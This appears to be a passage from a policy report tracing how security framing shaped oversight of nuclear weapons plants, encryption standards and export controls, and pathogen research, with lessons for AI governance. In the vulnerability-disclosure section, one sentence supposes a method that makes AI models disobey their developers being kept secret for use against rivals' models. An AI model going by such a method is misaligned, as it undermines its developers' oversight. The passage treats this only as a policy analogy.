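| Main ways in for outsiders | Licensing hearings, courts, state laws | Requests for records, pollution laws, criminal investigation |

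The gap is even wider if the count starts in 1954, when Congress first allowed private reactors. Civilian nuclear power got a separate regulator just 20 years later.

The environmental act that opened reactor licensing in 1971 helped critics of nuclear weapons much less. In 1981 the Supreme Court considered a case about Navy bunkers in Hawaii that could hold nuclear bombs. The Navy would not say whether it planned to store any there. The Court held that the Navy might well have to study the environmental effects, but that judges could not check whether it had, because its plans were secret. This case is the best evidence in the nuclear record that secrecy, and not just a lack of interest or suitable laws, can keep a monopoly closed.

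Secrecy gave the Department of Energy less protection from laws that applied to ordinary waste, because a state inspector could detect mercury in a creek without a security clearance. In 1984 a federal court in Tennessee ruled that the department's bomb plant at Oak Ridge had to obey the federal hazardous waste law, rejecting the department's argument that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it.

### Was it the security frame?

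Civilian nuclear power and weapons production differed in ownership as well as framing. Private companies ran most civilian reactors, while the government owned the bomb factories. Governments often exempt themselves from rules they impose on others, so ownership may also explain why the two were regulated differently. But federal ownership alone did not keep regulators out. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that sells electricity, has to get licences for its reactors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission like any private utility.

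The department's science laboratories complicate this. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York ran a reactor that produced neutron beams for physics research rather than plutonium for bombs. The department regulated it anyway, because the exemption Congress had written for the Commission covered all the Commission's facilities. In 1997 Brookhaven found that radioactive tritium had been leaking from the reactor's fuel pool into the groundwater, probably for years.

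Self-regulation at the physics laboratories outlasted any security reason for it, since nobody needed to protect their experiments from Soviet spies. That makes it a better example of lock-in than self-regulation at Hanford, where the Soviet threat was real until shortly after Congress created the safety board. Self-regulation at the laboratories was also hard to end. In 1995 an advisory committee told the department to accept outside regulation of nearly all its nuclear facilities. The department tried a pilot scheme but gave up on outside regulation in 1999, arguing that the benefits would not justify the cost.

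Britain followed a similar path. In 1957 a reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire. Parliament responded in 1959 with a licensing law for commercial reactors, which exempted the government's own sites, including Windscale. The bomb factories at Aldermaston and Burghfield did not get licences until 1997. The British case makes it less likely that the American gap was an accident of congressional politics, though two countries are a very small sample and their officials worked closely together.

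The security frame explains much less about why the civilian monopoly arose. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* says that in the 1950s and 1960s Americans heard nuclear energy described almost entirely in terms of social progress and economic competitiveness. Davis also stresses the Joint Committee's "positive sense of mission" about developing nuclear power. But enthusiasm and fear are hard to separate here, because "atoms for peace" was also a tool of Cold War diplomacy.

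Much of the industry's later decline was financial. Between 1972 and 1982, building costs rose, electricity demand fell short of expectations, and utilities cancelled plants on which they had already spent more than $15 billion. According to the ScienceBase catalogue's summary of a book by the sociologist John Campbell, the industry's failure to standardise its reactors also contributed. *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (Koomey 2013) argues that it was not, because the industry was already in serious trouble. American utilities had placed their last reactor order of the century the year before the accident. The weapons plants had no customers who could refuse to buy, so the lack of market pressure alone would have made them slower to change.

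The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, helped to open the American weapons plants. After it, Americans noticed that one of Hanford's reactors also used graphite and had no modern containment building, and the department shut it down in January 1987. The Cold War was also easing by then. Without these events, the 42 years might well have been longer.

Baumgartner and Jones's theory can't show how much each cause contributed. *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change* (Shockley, 2017) argues that the theory mainly describes how policy changes and does not establish why. *Nuclear Energy* (2006) applies the theory to the rise and fall of civilian nuclear power in Britain and finds some support for it, but also weaknesses.

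Having a separate regulator also does not prove that the plants became safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) examines whether the heavier scrutiny of the 1970s improved the safety of American reactors in operation, but warns that the data cannot establish cause and effect. The comparison between reactors and bombs is good evidence about who could ask questions and get answers, but weaker evidence about how many accidents those answers prevented.

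### The return of the promoters

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to speed up. The order gave the Commission at most eighteen months to decide on an application for a new reactor, and until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. It also required the Commission to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk, and called for staff cuts. Trump complained in the order that the Commission had guarded against remote risks without enough regard for the geopolitical harm of doing so. Three weeks later he dismissed one of the commissioners.

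Other orders signed the same day sought to bypass the Commission. One told the Department of Energy to approve test reactors under its own authority. Another, which cited national security, promoted reactors for military bases and for AI data centres at the department's sites. Both relied on exemptions that go back to the Atomic Energy Acts. The same official could again promote a reactor and judge its safety, half a century after Congress separated the two jobs.

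Legislators also helped. In July 2025 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a hearing titled "The New Atomic Age". Its subjects included the commercial prospects of advanced reactors and ways for Congress to strengthen nuclear power (Nuclear News, *House Oversight Committee schedules hearing on nuclear energy*, 2025). In 1960 that subcommittee would have had no say in nuclear policy. When many venues are open, both an industry's supporters and its opponents can use them.

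These changes have mixed implications for lock-in. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still exists because only Congress can abolish it. In that sense, the 1974 reform has lasted longer than the monopoly it replaced. But the old exemptions also survived, and they were available when a president wanted to use them. It will take years of operating experience to learn whether the new rules make reactors less safe.

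### What carries over to AI

Scholars often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the comparison. Critics say AI differs because it is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because it can show which policies would not work for AI.

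Private development of AI matters most for the lock-in argument. In 1946 the American government owned the bomb factories, the fissile material and most of the expertise, so it could decide who learned about the technology. Frontier AI models belong to companies, and more than a billion people use AI. Outside researchers can look for faults in a public model without anyone's permission, while people living near the Hanford plant could not inspect it themselves. But outside researchers cannot test models that companies use only in-house, or check the results of classified tests.

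The nuclear record on secrecy applies better to AI. In a study of the Manhattan Project that Hatz reviews, Toby Ord stresses that Soviet spies got through the project's security. He concludes that nobody should put off AI safety work until just before powerful systems arrive, because rivals would be close behind even with wartime security. Secrecy that fails to stop a determined adversary may still be very effective at keeping information from the public. The Soviet Union had the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but people living next to the plutonium factory did not learn what they had breathed until 1986.

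Some people who worry about misaligned AI nevertheless want to borrow from the Atomic Energy Act. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. Mark and Scher expect First Amendment problems, since the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to block publication. Courts have never finally ruled on the Act's own restrictions on publishing. In 1979 a judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

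Such a law could slow the spread of methods for building dangerous systems, but it could also hide evidence that those systems were failing unless it separated the two kinds of information from the start. The 1957 law did something like this for reactors by requiring the Commission to publish its advisers' safety reports, but nobody did the equivalent for Hanford.

The other large difference is that reactors changed slowly enough for a regulator created after 28 years to still oversee most of the plants Americans would ever build, which would not be true of frontier models. The hearings and court cases that opened the civilian half also depended on outsiders' legal right to take part in licensing, and American law has no such process for AI.

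### Venues, actors and instruments

The security frame did not lock in the institutions that oversaw civilian nuclear energy. The Commission and the Joint Committee were both gone within 31 years of their creation, and the committees and courts that replaced them did not depend on either. Oversight of the weapons plants came much closer to being locked in, because one department still both runs the plants and sets their safety rules, and the outside board can only advise. A real adversary justified some of this for most of the period, so the self-regulated science laboratories are the clearest case of an arrangement that continued after the reason for it was gone.

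The same pattern held for outsiders, who took part in decisions about reactors from the late 1960s but had almost no part in decisions about weapons plants until the mid-1980s. They were most effective when they needed only a statute and a public document, and least effective when the government could refuse to say whether there was anything to discuss.

The legal instruments have lasted longest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still licenses reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, restricted data is still classified from the moment it is created, and the exemption for the government's own reactors is still in force. Licensing has probably lasted because it remains useful, and most countries with reactors use something similar. The exemption is harder to justify on safety grounds, yet in 2025 it gave officials a way to bypass the regulator that Congress had created to separate safety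 oversight from the promotion of nuclear energy.

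## Cybersecurity: contested venues and abandoned controls

Computer security reversed the pattern in nuclear energy, where the legal instruments outlasted the institutions that first used them. The American government largely gave up its export controls on encryption in 2000, but the National Security Agency (NSA) kept much of its influence over civilian computer standards even after Congress passed a law to reduce it. The NSA protects the government's secret communications and also intercepts and decodes other people's, so a flaw in widely used software makes its first job harder and its second easier.

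### Who sets standards for civilian computers

In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984). It covered both classified information and "sensitive, but unclassified" government information, because individually harmless items can reveal secrets when combined. The directive made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for computer security, with power to review and approve all standards. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian laboratory in the Commerce Department, could issue computer security standards only with a steering group's approval. The group included the secretary of defense and the director of central intelligence, but nobody from Commerce.

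The NSA may have wanted this job first and helped write the security definition that gave it the job, much as ambitious committee chairs in Congress describe issues to suit their committees. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by a privacy advocacy group, quotes an internal memo in which an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive. If so, this is a less clear case than it appears of a security definition sending a problem to a security body.

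The U.S. Congress objected in less than four years with the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which made the Bureau of Standards responsible for protecting sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers. The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's guidelines only as far as it judged them suitable. Only the president could overrule a standard, and he had to promptly notify two congressional committees if he did. Classified systems and some military ones stayed outside the Bureau's authority.

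The Bureau, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), soon gave some of this authority back. The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) reported that NIST's acting director and the NSA's director had signed a memorandum of understanding that March. Milton Socolar of Congress's audit office, who examined the memorandum for a House subcommittee, explained in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (1989) that each agency would choose three members of a working group to review new security techniques before they became public. If the agencies could not settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and from there it could go to the president. Work on the matter would stop while the dispute continued.

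Congress had wanted to know whenever a president overruled a civilian standard. A clause in the memorandum would let a president stop a standard before it existed, leaving no overruling to report. NIST replied that the clause covered only new research projects. Socolar thought the NSA could cause long delays even under that reading.

In a bulletin, NIST (1991) told federal agencies that the act and a later classified White House directive had clarified who was responsible for what. The 1984 directive had also covered civilian systems, whereas the later one dealt with national security systems, so the legal venue had changed. The 1989 memorandum did not bind the secretary of commerce. Its wording shows that the NSA could have blocked a standard, but not that it ever did.

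### A random-number generator with a likely back door

The best evidence that the NSA's influence mattered comes from a standard that NIST published in 2006. Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The standard approved several methods of generating these numbers, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC.

Dual_EC uses two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. In each round, the generator outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of *sQ* and takes the horizontal coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number. If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, they can multiply *sQ* by *d* to get *sP*. This lets them turn one round's output into the next secret number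 and predict everything that follows. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

The NSA supplied the recommended *P* and *Q*. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes reviews of the affair by outside experts. One reviewer, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, found it "highly likely" that the NSA had built in a back door, though he believed NIST had acted in good faith. Researchers had pointed out in 2005 that a back door was possible, and others showed in 2006 that the outputs were not quite random. NIST could have fixed the outputs by leaving out more bits, which would also have made the back door impractical to use, but the NSA said the fix was unnecessary and NIST agreed.

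NIST let companies choose their own points, but a company that wanted NIST to certify its product had to include the original ones. NIST recommended against using Dual_EC only in September 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. By then, more than 50 certified products included Dual_EC, though many may never have used it.

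Felten's account doesn't show the NSA threatening to take a dispute to the president. NIST's staff told the reviewers that they had concentrated on other methods, where they had more expertise. They also said they had asked whether Dual_EC had a back door when they should have asked whether it could have one. The NSA's influence therefore seems to have come mostly from its mathematicians, whom Congress could not move to NIST by passing a law. The Visiting Committee recommended that NIST hire more experts and be ready to reject the NSA's advice.

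NIST had reasons to listen to the NSA. Felten credits the NSA with strengthening two earlier standards, although it also pushed for a shorter key in one of them, the 1977 Data Encryption Standard. NIST also says a 2002 law directs it to consult agencies such as the NSA. A revised 2010 memorandum dropped the route to the president but kept the joint review before publication.

Outsiders found both faults in Dual_EC because NIST had published the method, but they can't look for faults in the NSA's classified test of AI models.

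### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments, and the State Department controlled its export as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that sellers needed a licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. For goods with both civilian and military uses, the Commerce Department considered whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere, but munitions law made no allowance for that. Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in ending the controls, but their account of the rules mostly agrees with government documents.

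By the 1990s banks and online shops needed encryption as much as armies did, and a system good enough for a billion-dollar transfer was also good enough for a top-secret message. American rules limited exports of strong encryption, but no law restricted it at home. The typical American computer company, however, made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want to pay for building two versions of each product, so the export rules weakened the products that Americans bought too. This fits the lock-in argument, since controls aimed at foreign adversaries made ordinary users less safe.

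The government loosened its export controls gradually, according to Diffie and Landau and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1992 a personal computer could try every 40-bit key in about a month, so the same machine would have needed more than 5,000 years to try every 56-bit key.

| From | Keys that companies could export fairly freely | Condition | Keys to try, compared with 40 bits |
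|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | An approved method | 1 |
| 1997 | 56 bits | A promise to develop products with key recovery, a way for others to obtain the key | About 65,000 times as many |
| 1998 | 56 bits | No such promise | The same |
| 2000 | Any length | A technical review, for most buyers | About 3 × 10²⁶ times as many for 128 bits |

Officials also tried to spread encryption that they could read. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, with federal agencies holding a copy of each chip's 80-bit key in separate parts. Hardly anyone wanted to buy it. EPIC traces the chip to the working group set up by the 1989 memorandum, so some of the same officials were involved in the fights over standards and exports.

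In November 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption exports from the State Department to Commerce. The White House (1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the importance of the market to the American economy. The move changed much less than one would expect from these reasons. Clinton's order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (White House, 1996), let the Departments of Defense and Justice review every licence application. Clinton also declared that courts could not examine whether foreigners already sold similar products, because that would reveal secrets. Even the staff who handled the applications came from the State Department.

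### What ended the controls

The best-known court case contributed less than its reputation suggests. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him that he needed a licence even for a paper describing it. He sued in 1995, and the following year Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech. In December 1996 she found the State Department's licensing system unconstitutional, but Clinton had just moved the controls to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to start again by challenging the new rules.

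Bernstein won again in May 1999, when an appeals panel ruled two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999) that the Commerce Department's export rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the refusal. The rules also treated code printed in a book differently from the same code on a disk.

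According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew its earlier opinion. The government then changed its rules again, the court dismissed the appeal, and in 2003 Patel held that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. The case put officials under pressure but left no binding appeals ruling against the controls.

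Commercial interest better explains the timing. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed five House committees and was headed for a vote of the full House. That September Vice President Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced that the administration would make similar changes by regulation. By acting first, the administration avoided a statute that it could not later have revised by itself. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* stresses that companies had allies among privacy advocates and technologists from across the political spectrum, so the pressure was not only commercial.

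The controls cost American companies sales, because customers who wanted strong encryption could buy it from European and Asian companies. European governments became less willing to follow American policy after reports of a large American-led interception network called Echelon. The European Union dropped controls among its members and close trading partners in June 2000, and the United States did the same a month later. The European decision came too late to explain the January reform, but it explains why the American rules loosened further.

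Freely available code made the controls harder to enforce. Philip Zimmermann's email program PGP used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the matter. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government didn't challenge it. By the late 1990s, volunteers around the world were writing software together, and the government had no single company it could require to apply for a licence.

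Diffie and Landau also point to the government's own needs. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough for them only if companies had a reason to build strong encryption into it. Some people with access to classified information had also come to favour reform. In 1996 a National Research Council panel, on which thirteen of the sixteen members had security clearances, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

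These pressures grew together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows how completely the controls had lost support. Weeks after the attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for new limits on encryption, but the Bush administration and the rest of Congress declined to join him, and he dropped the idea. Some smaller controls survived. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists a technical review before sale, reports after export and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments.

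In *Locked Down*, Leicht doubts that AI will escape control the way encryption did. He treats encryption as a rare case in which a modern state failed to lock a technology down, because it was so hard for the state to get hold of. AI depends on chips and data centres, which are easier to control. This argument is convincing for models that run only on a company's own computers. A model whose weights anyone can download is more like PGP, and Leicht expects officials to put pressure on such models first for that reason. But a government couldn't easily recall a model once people had downloaded it, just as it couldn't recall PGP, so it would have to act before release.

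### Secure design and the duty to report

Export controls on encryption restricted what companies could sell abroad but did not require anyone to write secure software. American software licences usually disclaim liability for damage caused by flaws, and courts have mostly enforced those disclaimers. Suing a software company over a flaw is much harder than suing a carmaker over faulty brakes.

In 2012 a group of senators proposed the Cybersecurity Act, which would have set security standards for critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed it as a burden on business. The sponsors made the standards voluntary, but in August the bill still fell eight votes short of the 60 it needed to go forward. In October Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", but the Senate blocked the bill again in November.

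President Obama then used an executive order to have NIST write a voluntary framework, which it published in 2014 after a year of open workshops. Companies use it to identify what they need to protect, detect attacks and recover from them. A civilian agency ran the process and anyone could take part, which counts against the premise that security problems end up being handled by security officials in private. In 2017 President Trump made the framework compulsory for federal agencies, so a voluntary framework can later become binding for some of its users.

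In March 2022, the year after ransomware shut down a major fuel pipeline, Congress passed a law to make incident reporting mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure. They would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian agency. But the requirement takes effect only when the agency issues a final rule. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026, more than four years after the law passed. Officials can use the reports to warn other potential victims, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests, so customers can't use them to find out which products keep failing.

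The fate of the 2012 bill suggests that the security frame is not to blame for all this, although officials who think about attackers may neglect the companies whose flaws let the attackers in. The security establishment supported the bill, but opponents of regulation defeated it. The frame wasn't strong enough to get even voluntary standards into law, and there is little sign that a safety frame would have done better with the same senators.

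### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

The security frame creates a more direct conflict when the government itself finds a flaw. If the government tells the vendor, the vendor can fix the flaw for everyone, including foreign targets. If it keeps the flaw secret, its spies can use it, but so can anyone else who finds it.

In 2017 the White House published the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the current rules for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. An agency that discovers an unknown flaw submits it to a board of officials from intelligence, defence and law enforcement agencies and from civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. The board considers how widely the product is used, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews that decision each year. The NSA provides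 the secretariat. Some flaws stay outside the process, for example where the government has agreed with a partner not to disclose them.

Attackers can get hold of a flaw that a government keeps secret, as happened earlier that year. An unknown group published a hacking tool that the NSA had built around a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month before, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, attackers used the flaw to spread ransomware called WannaCry around the world, and English hospitals had to cancel appointments and operations.

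Civilian departments have a formal say in these decisions, which is more than they had under the 1984 directive. Outsiders still can't check whether the board decides well, because the flaws it chooses not to disclose are secret. A similar conflict could arise in AI testing if someone finds a way to make models disobey their developers, since the government might want American companies to fix the problem but also want to use the method against a rival's models.

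### Alarm without emergency powers

*Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), by Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum, extends Wæver's theory of securitization to explain how computer security became national security. It identifies three ways of talking that are typical of cybersecurity. In "hypersecuritization", speakers describe a chain of disasters, such as an attack on one network that brings down banks, power and transport, although nothing on that scale has yet happened. With "everyday security practices", they tie the threat to ordinary experience, so that a careless employee with a weak password becomes a danger to the country. "Technification" presents the problem as one that only experts can understand, which makes their decisions look politically neutral.

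The main example is Estonia in 2007. After the government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic. Estonian officials and journalists presented this as an attack on the nation, and some called it the first cyber war, though it killed nobody and the sites recovered.

Technification describes the case of the random-number standard well, since NIST deferred to the NSA on a question it found too specialised. The talk of careless employees may also help explain why public campaigns about passwords came so much more easily than vendor liability.

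Cybersecurity is hard to call securitized because Wæver's theory requires an audience to accept exceptional measures. American senators heard Panetta compare the threat to Pearl Harbor and then refused to pass even an ordinary bill. Hansen and Nissenbaum can fairly answer that officials took some exceptional measures without asking the public, as Reagan did with his directive. But in that case, the alarming speeches explain much less of what the government did.

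### An agency that outlasted its instrument

Export controls on encryption do not qualify as lock-in under the three tests. They did outlast their original purpose, because officials went on treating encryption as a munition long after civilians needed it. But the drawbacks of keeping the controls grew faster than the drawbacks of abandoning them, and most were gone within about eight years of the first concession.

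The NSA's influence is harder to classify. Congress changed the venue by statute in 1988, and NIST has written the civilian standards ever since. The NSA stayed involved through a memorandum, a legal duty to consult it and, above all, its expertise. Its original reason for taking part, protecting secrets, still applies, so its role cannot yet be called locked in. The test of costs points more clearly to lock-in, because NIST would have to hire its own mathematicians to replace the NSA's advice.

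Outsiders had far more success in cybersecurity than with nuclear weapons plants. They could write encryption software, sell it abroad, publish it as a book, and find faults in a public standard. They got a rule removed and discredited an algorithm, but NIST still lacked the staff to judge the next proposal by itself.

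## Biotechnology: a safety frame first, a security frame later

In American biotechnology, the safety frame came first. Scientists wrote rules to stop engineered microbes from escaping, and about twenty years later Congress restricted access to germs that terrorists might want. If the first frame tends to last, the scientists' rules should have survived the later alarm about bioterrorism and kept security officials in a minor role.

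### Rules written by scientists

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a method called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from dangerous microbes would infect laboratory workers. They proposed a temporary halt, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the work. They agreed that riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and that nobody should yet do the most dangerous experiments.

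Kuzma (2022), in *Governance of Gene-edited Plants*, applies several theories of policy change, including Baumgartner and Jones's, to the meeting and what followed. The organisers invited mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and journalists, and limited the discussion to the hazards of laboratory work. One of them later explained that they hoped to avoid government rules that would be "too rigid, too hard to reverse, and too hard to work within". They defined the problem narrowly partly to prevent this kind of lock-in.

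The Asilomar meeting also left out weapons. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told participants at the start that they would not discuss biological warfare. The omission was more defensible in 1975 than it looks now. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, was starting a secret programme to engineer more dangerous germs. The Asilomar rules relied on scientists' good faith, so they could not restrain those working for a government that wanted a weapon.

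The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar agreement into guidelines in June 1976. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee drafted them and reviewed the riskiest experiments. The committee met in public, and NIH later added more members from outside science. The guidelines forbade some work that a weapon-maker might want, such as putting the gene for botulinum toxin into bacteria, but only because an accident could be dangerous.

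NIH could enforce the guidelines only by withholding grants, so a company without federal money could legally ignore them. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them binding on everyone in the city. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced several bills to do the same for the whole country. Universities and scientific organisations lobbied against the bills, and scientists assured legislators that their own warnings at Asilomar had overstated the risks. None of the bills passed, so the safety frame did not lead to a national law even when it had no serious competitor.

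### Dividing the products among agencies

In 1983 NIH approved an outdoor test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. Three environmental groups and two individuals sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, the law that opponents of nuclear reactors had used in the Calvert Cliffs case. In 1985 a federal appeals court agreed that NIH had not paid enough attention to environmental harm.

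The White House responded in 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. Its premise was that engineered organisms posed no new kinds of risk, so agencies should regulate each product under existing laws, regardless of how it was made. Kuzma describes how far the agencies had to stretch those laws. The Agriculture Department treated engineered crops as possible "plant pests", because engineers usually inserted new genes using DNA from a bacterium that causes plant disease. The Environmental Protection Agency treated engineered microbes as toxic chemicals. The Food and Drug Administration asked companies to consult it voluntarily about new foods.

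Later, crop developers could edit genes without the bacterium's DNA, and after 2011 the Agriculture Department exempted most gene-edited crops from review. Officials had defined the problem to fit a 1957 law, and that definition still affected what they could regulate.

Biotechnology policy also had some of the faults that critics blame on security frames. Bastian's *Biotechnology and the United States Department of Agriculture* (1990) examined the problems of having a department regulate a technology it also promoted, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. The Scientist's *Critics Rip U.S. Biotechnology Panel* reported complaints that the White House committee on biotechnology met in private and hid its work from the public. So neither secrecy nor a conflict of interest is good evidence of a security frame.

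*Promotion Versus Precaution* (Sheingate, 2006) uses congressional hearings to trace how the United States came to promote genetically modified crops but take a cautious approach to stem cells and cloning. The hearings differed by product in the kind of committee that held them, the attention members paid to risks and benefits, and the mix of interest groups that took part. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, each product had its own image and venue. Biotechnology was too broad a category for a single frame to determine policy, and the same may be true of AI.

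Sheingate argues that many of the differences between American and European policy arose because institutions reinforced past choices. McManigal (2013), in *Controlling Controversial Science*, reaches a similar conclusion using Pierson's criteria for increasing returns. When genetically modified foods met protests in the 1990s, the United States had a working system for approving them, whereas Europe's was unfinished and its consumers were still shaken by mad cow disease. The positions were reversed for embryo research. Britain had passed a law in 1990 and later allowed stem cell research, while the United States had no comparable structure and restricted federal funding in 2001. In both cases, the side with an established procedure ended up with the more permissive policy. But Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2005) traces the transatlantic dispute over crops to different framings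 of the risks in the 1980s, so the frames may have shaped the institutions.

### A list of dangerous germs

Security rules for pathogens predate the anthrax letters of 2001. Morse (2015), who co-chaired the committee that designed the first of these rules, recounts their history in *Pathogen Security*. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail. No law prevented him from buying them, but he had used a fake laboratory letterhead, so he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

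Congress responded with an anti-terrorism law in April 1996 that required the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. The department's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put the rules into effect a year later. It took its 42 "select agents" from a list that governments already used for export controls, so here too officials adapted an existing tool. The process was more open than the lock-in argument implies. The American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 members for comments, and officials adopted many of the suggestions they received.

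In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain, but the CDC could not give a complete list, because laboratories had to register only if they sent or received an agent. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess any biological agent without a peaceful purpose. It also barred some people from handling select agents, including anyone convicted of a serious crime. A second law, in June 2002, required every laboratory that possessed a select agent to register and everyone with access to pass a security check by the Justice Department.

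These checks did little to protect against trusted insiders. The Justice Department concluded that the spores in the letters had come from a federal laboratory. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter rules for the most dangerous agents. Laboratories that hold these agents must now assess their staff continually and train them to report suspicious behaviour.

### What the security rules cost

In 2010 Dias and colleagues published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on whether the two laws had harmed research. They counted scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, and compared the totals with federal funding. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not a select agent. Morse reports the averages:

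| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

By the study's own estimate, select agent research became two to five times as expensive. But the cost per paper also rose for the control. Adjusted for that increase, the cost per paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and only 1.5 for Ebola.

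Even these adjusted figures probably exaggerate the effect of the rules. Funding for research on likely weapons grew quickly after the attacks, and a grant may take years to produce a paper. The study also did not account for the kind of research being done, and animal experiments in high-containment laboratories are expensive with or without background checks. One control organism cannot correct for all this, especially since bioterrorism had not made it a funding priority.

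The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reported the findings, but its headline fits only some of them. Scientists published more papers on both germs after 2002, and more institutions took part. New researchers entered the field, though many soon left, and international collaboration on anthrax declined. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had paid for security upgrades with research money. Yet in a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of respondents agreed that these agents should be regulated.

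### From H5N1 to the 2026 policy

The list did not cover the risk that a well-intentioned scientist might create something worse than any germ on it. In 2004 the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise on "dual-use" research, legitimate work whose results someone could misuse. NIH managed the board, whose members included scientists and security experts.

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in people. That December the board advised both teams to publish without the details that others would need to repeat the work. In March 2012, after reviewing revised papers, it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's main findings.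 Dutch officials insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. The State Department had made a similar demand of Daniel Bernstein over his paper on encryption.

The board was deciding who should be able to read about the experiments, which is a security question. Its review came too late to prevent the risk that the virus would escape, because the laboratories had already made it. A policy issued in March 2012 called for earlier review, but it covered only fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment.

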